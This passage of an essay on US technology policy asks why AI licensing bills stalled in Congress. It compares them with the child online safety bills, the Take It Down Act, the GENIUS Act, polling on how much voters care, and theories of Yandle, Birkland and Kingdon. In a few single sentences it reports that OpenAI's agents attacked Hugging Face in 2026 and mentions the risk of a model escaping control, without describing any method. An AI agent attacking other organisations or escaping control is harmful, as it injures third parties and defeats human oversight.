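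There was money on several sides of the debate over children's online safety. KFF Health News' *Fears about kids' online safety unite Democrats and Republicans* counted about 70 organisations lobbying on the issue in 2026. Apple supported the Senate bill. Meta spent $10 million on television advertisements for its teenage accounts, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had given about the same amount to a non-profit aligned with Trump. These figures don't show what effect the spending had.

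The case weakens the explanation about voters. At least 35 of that year's Senate nominees had sponsored bills to curb social media, started investigations or publicly attacked the companies, so candidates plainly thought the subject mattered to the public. The case also complicates the argument about the pass mark, because 91 senators voted for a bill that used "reasonable care", a standard about as vague as "acceptable risk". The vagueness hurt the bill later, when critics argued that platforms unsure of their duties would remove lawful speech to be safe. A frontier safety bill with a loose standard could therefore pass one chamber and stall in the other, but someone would first have to bring it to a vote.

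### The Take It Down Act

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, after teenagers found that classmates were making fake nude pictures of them. The Senate passed it that December without a recorded vote, but the House did not take it up before the Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February, again without objection, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2. It became law eleven months after it was first introduced.

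Victims and their families asked for the bill, and Melania Trump took up their cause. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap all supported it, so it faced no expensive opposition campaign. Civil liberties groups warned that people could abuse the removal process to silence lawful speech, but few members were worried enough to vote no.

The bill's easily checked standard was part of its advantage. A platform has 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request, so a regulator can judge compliance by comparing the two times. Most large platforms already had systems for removing such images, so the duty required little new work. The act shows that Congress can regulate technology. It is weaker evidence that Congress could pass a broad law making companies change their main products, which is closer to what a licence for frontier models would do.

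### The GENIUS Act

Stablecoins are digital tokens that their issuers promise to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers hold reserves to keep that promise, and token owners lose money if the reserves are missing. Issuers wanted federal rules because banks and ordinary customers would trust a regulated token more. A House committee approved a stablecoin bill in July 2023, but it lapsed when that Congress ended, as the AI bills did.

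The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, and its affiliates then spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional races. About $40 million of that went against Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee and a cryptocurrency sceptic, who lost. The industry became a major power in Washington through campaign donations and lobbying, according to Associated Press (2025).

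Senators introduced the GENIUS Act on 4 February 2025. The Senate passed it on 17 June by 68 votes to 30, and the House passed it a month later by 308 to 122, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *The GENIUS Act of 2025* (2025). Trump signed it the next day. Axios' *Trump takes victory lap over signing stablecoin bill he championed* (2025) called it the first US law to regulate the cryptocurrency industry.

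The GENIUS Act is a licensing law. Only approved issuers may issue payment stablecoins in the United States, and companies that are not banks can apply for a special federal charter, as Manatt's *GENIUS Act Passes Congress; Big Bipartisan Support for Digital Asset Regulation* (2025) explains. An application counts as approved if the regulator does not decide it within 120 days, which resembles the default in Romney's bill. Less than three months before Trump signed the act, Altman told Cruz that requiring prior government approval for AI would be disastrous, while Congress was already working on prior approval for stablecoins.

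Stablecoins were easier to license than language models because accountants can check an issuer's reserves. The GENIUS Act requires full backing in dollars or similar assets, and annual audits for issuers with more than $50 billion in tokens, according to The Block's *Trump signs stablecoin GENIUS Act* (2025). An issuer that had sold 60 billion one-dollar tokens and held $59 billion in reserves would fail the backing requirement, and any competent accountant could show why. Nobody could make a similar calculation of the chance that a model will escape control.

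Stablecoin issuers also had more to gain from a licence, because it brings in customers who would otherwise stay away. OpenAI already had an enormous number of customers without one, so an AI licence would mainly have delayed it, though it might also have gained some advantage over smaller rivals. This helps explain why the stablecoin industry spent money to get its law and the AI industry didn't, even if AI executives were neither hypocritical nor changed their minds.

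The GENIUS Act is the strongest evidence for the explanation that AI licensing lacked a strong enough push, though it is a single case. Trump wanted that law, but his family's stake in a company that issued a stablecoin complicates the comparison. No president has wanted an AI licensing law in the same way. Biden asked Congress for a privacy law instead, and Trump's June 2026 order provided only for voluntary testing.

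### Rivalry with China

China was not the deciding issue in any of these cases, and two of them still ended without a law, so technology bills can fail in Congress without a foreign rival. In at least one case where China was central, the rivalry led to a law quickly. The bill forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok passed the House in March 2024, eight days after members introduced it, and became law the following month.

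Competition with other countries can also be an argument for regulation. Trump justified the GENIUS Act as a way to make the United States the "crypto capital of the world", and the act's supporters argued that clear rules would keep companies and customers in America. Some supporters of an AI law made the same argument about trust in American models.

The timing also limits how much rivalry can explain. In 2023 it was one worry among several, and Altman and Blumenthal both raised it while still supporting a licence. By 2025 it had become the main argument against prior approval for both Altman and Cruz. Rivalry probably made licensing harder to revive in 2025 and 2026, but it cannot be the main reason nobody introduced a licensing bill in 2023.

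### What voters wanted and how much they cared

Polls have found majorities in favour of regulating AI since 2023, the year of Altman's testimony. That year, two-thirds of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT told the Pew Research Center they worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots than that it would go too far. In Pew results published in April 2025, 58 per cent of adults gave that answer to a similar question about AI in general. Gallup found the same year that 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

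These figures measure support but, like the show of hands at Schumer's first forum, not which rules people had in mind. A politician also needs to know an issue's salience, or how much weight people give it when they vote.

Gallup measures something close to salience by asking people each month to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list. No more than 1 per cent named technology in July 2024 or the months before (Gallup 2024). The share was still 1 per cent or less in every month from March to September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. That September, 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership and 13 per cent named the cost of living. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of the leading companies were again warning the public.

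The November exit poll seemed to point the other way, with 56 per cent of voters calling data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote, but only 23 per cent chose "crucial", Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The gap is partly due to method, because the exit poll named the subject, whereas Gallup's respondents had to think of it themselves. A voter can also care about a data centre without ranking it above inflation. In an October Pew report, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, Hartig (2026) found that the economy was the top issue for supporters of both parties.

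The target of the anger also differed. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans opposed a local data centre, 48 per cent of them strongly. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reported a survey that asked people for their reasons that August. Environmental damage came up most, at 28 per cent, followed by noise and other effects on daily life at 15 per cent. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Views of AI and of data centres are connected, however. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed local data centres. Sherrod Brown, whom the cryptocurrency industry had helped to defeat in 2024, made the issue central to his campaign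 and won a Senate seat.

The fact that few voters made AI their top issue doesn't fully explain why the bills of 2023 and 2024 stalled, because Congress wrote stablecoin rules when hardly anyone was demanding them. When the public isn't watching, legislators hear mostly from organised groups, and the result depends on what those groups want. Cryptocurrency companies wanted a law, while the best-funded groups lobbying on AI wanted lighter rules or one national standard. The groups that wanted binding safety duties were small and newer to Washington.

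The share of Americans who name AI or technology as the top problem could rise. In July 2026, 96 forecasters answering *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* on the forecasting site Metaculus had a combined estimate of about 12 per cent for January 2028. Some of them thought this far too high, since the share had barely moved in three years.

### Accounts from political science

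Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which Andreessen turned against the AI companies, comes from a theory of why some regulations succeed. Yandle argued in 1983 that a rule does best with both kinds of supporter, because the moralists give politicians a respectable reason to back it and the profiteers pay for the campaign. The Take It Down Act fits loosely, since families acted as the Baptists and companies at least did not object. On AI, the two groups never backed the same text. The people most afraid of extinction wanted a halt or a strict licence, and by 2025 the companies wanted relief from state laws. Andreessen's charge is also weakened by OpenAI's low spending, since bootleggers are supposed to pay for the campaign. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about 500 times as much on the 2024 elections as OpenAI had spent on federal lobbying the year before. Yandle's theory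 does not explain the GENIUS Act, which passed with plenty of bootleggers and few Baptists. It also does not explain when laws pass, or what happens when a bill has both kinds of supporter but is held up by the Senate's rules.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines focusing events as sudden, uncommon and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. They help groups that have been losing an argument, because everyone can see the problem. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The attack on Hugging Face was sudden and unusual, but it injured no one and produced no pictures, and most of the public had never heard of the victim. Three bills still followed within two weeks.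 The oil law took 17 months, and an AI law on the same schedule would arrive in December 2027, so it is too early to call the attack a failed focusing event. Birkland's theory explains attention better than it explains laws. He found that nuclear accidents changed policy less because organised supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already deadlocked, and nobody can say beforehand how bad an event has to be to change policy.

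John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) comes closest to describing 2023. Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers about health and transport policy in the late 1970s and concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop mostly separately. A law becomes possible when all three come together, often briefly, in what he called a policy window, and someone has to be ready with a proposal that specialists have already debated for years. In May 2023 Congress had a problem it took seriously and leaders willing to listen, but the proposals were a few sentences of testimony. By the time Romney's group had a bill with a workable test for weapons risks, that Congress was almost over and the next president was hostile. The theory's weakness is that an analyst can always say something was missing after a bill fails, and Kingdon offered no way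 to measure how open a window was.

His account does suggest looking at how much time Congress had left. When members returned on 30 November 2026, they had three working weeks left, and government funding was due to run out after 11 December, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). The defence bill was also unfinished. Two weeks before members returned, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators still hoped to use that bill to protect children online. Those senators had already won a 91–3 vote and had been trying for more than four years, whereas the FRONTIER Act had not had a committee vote.
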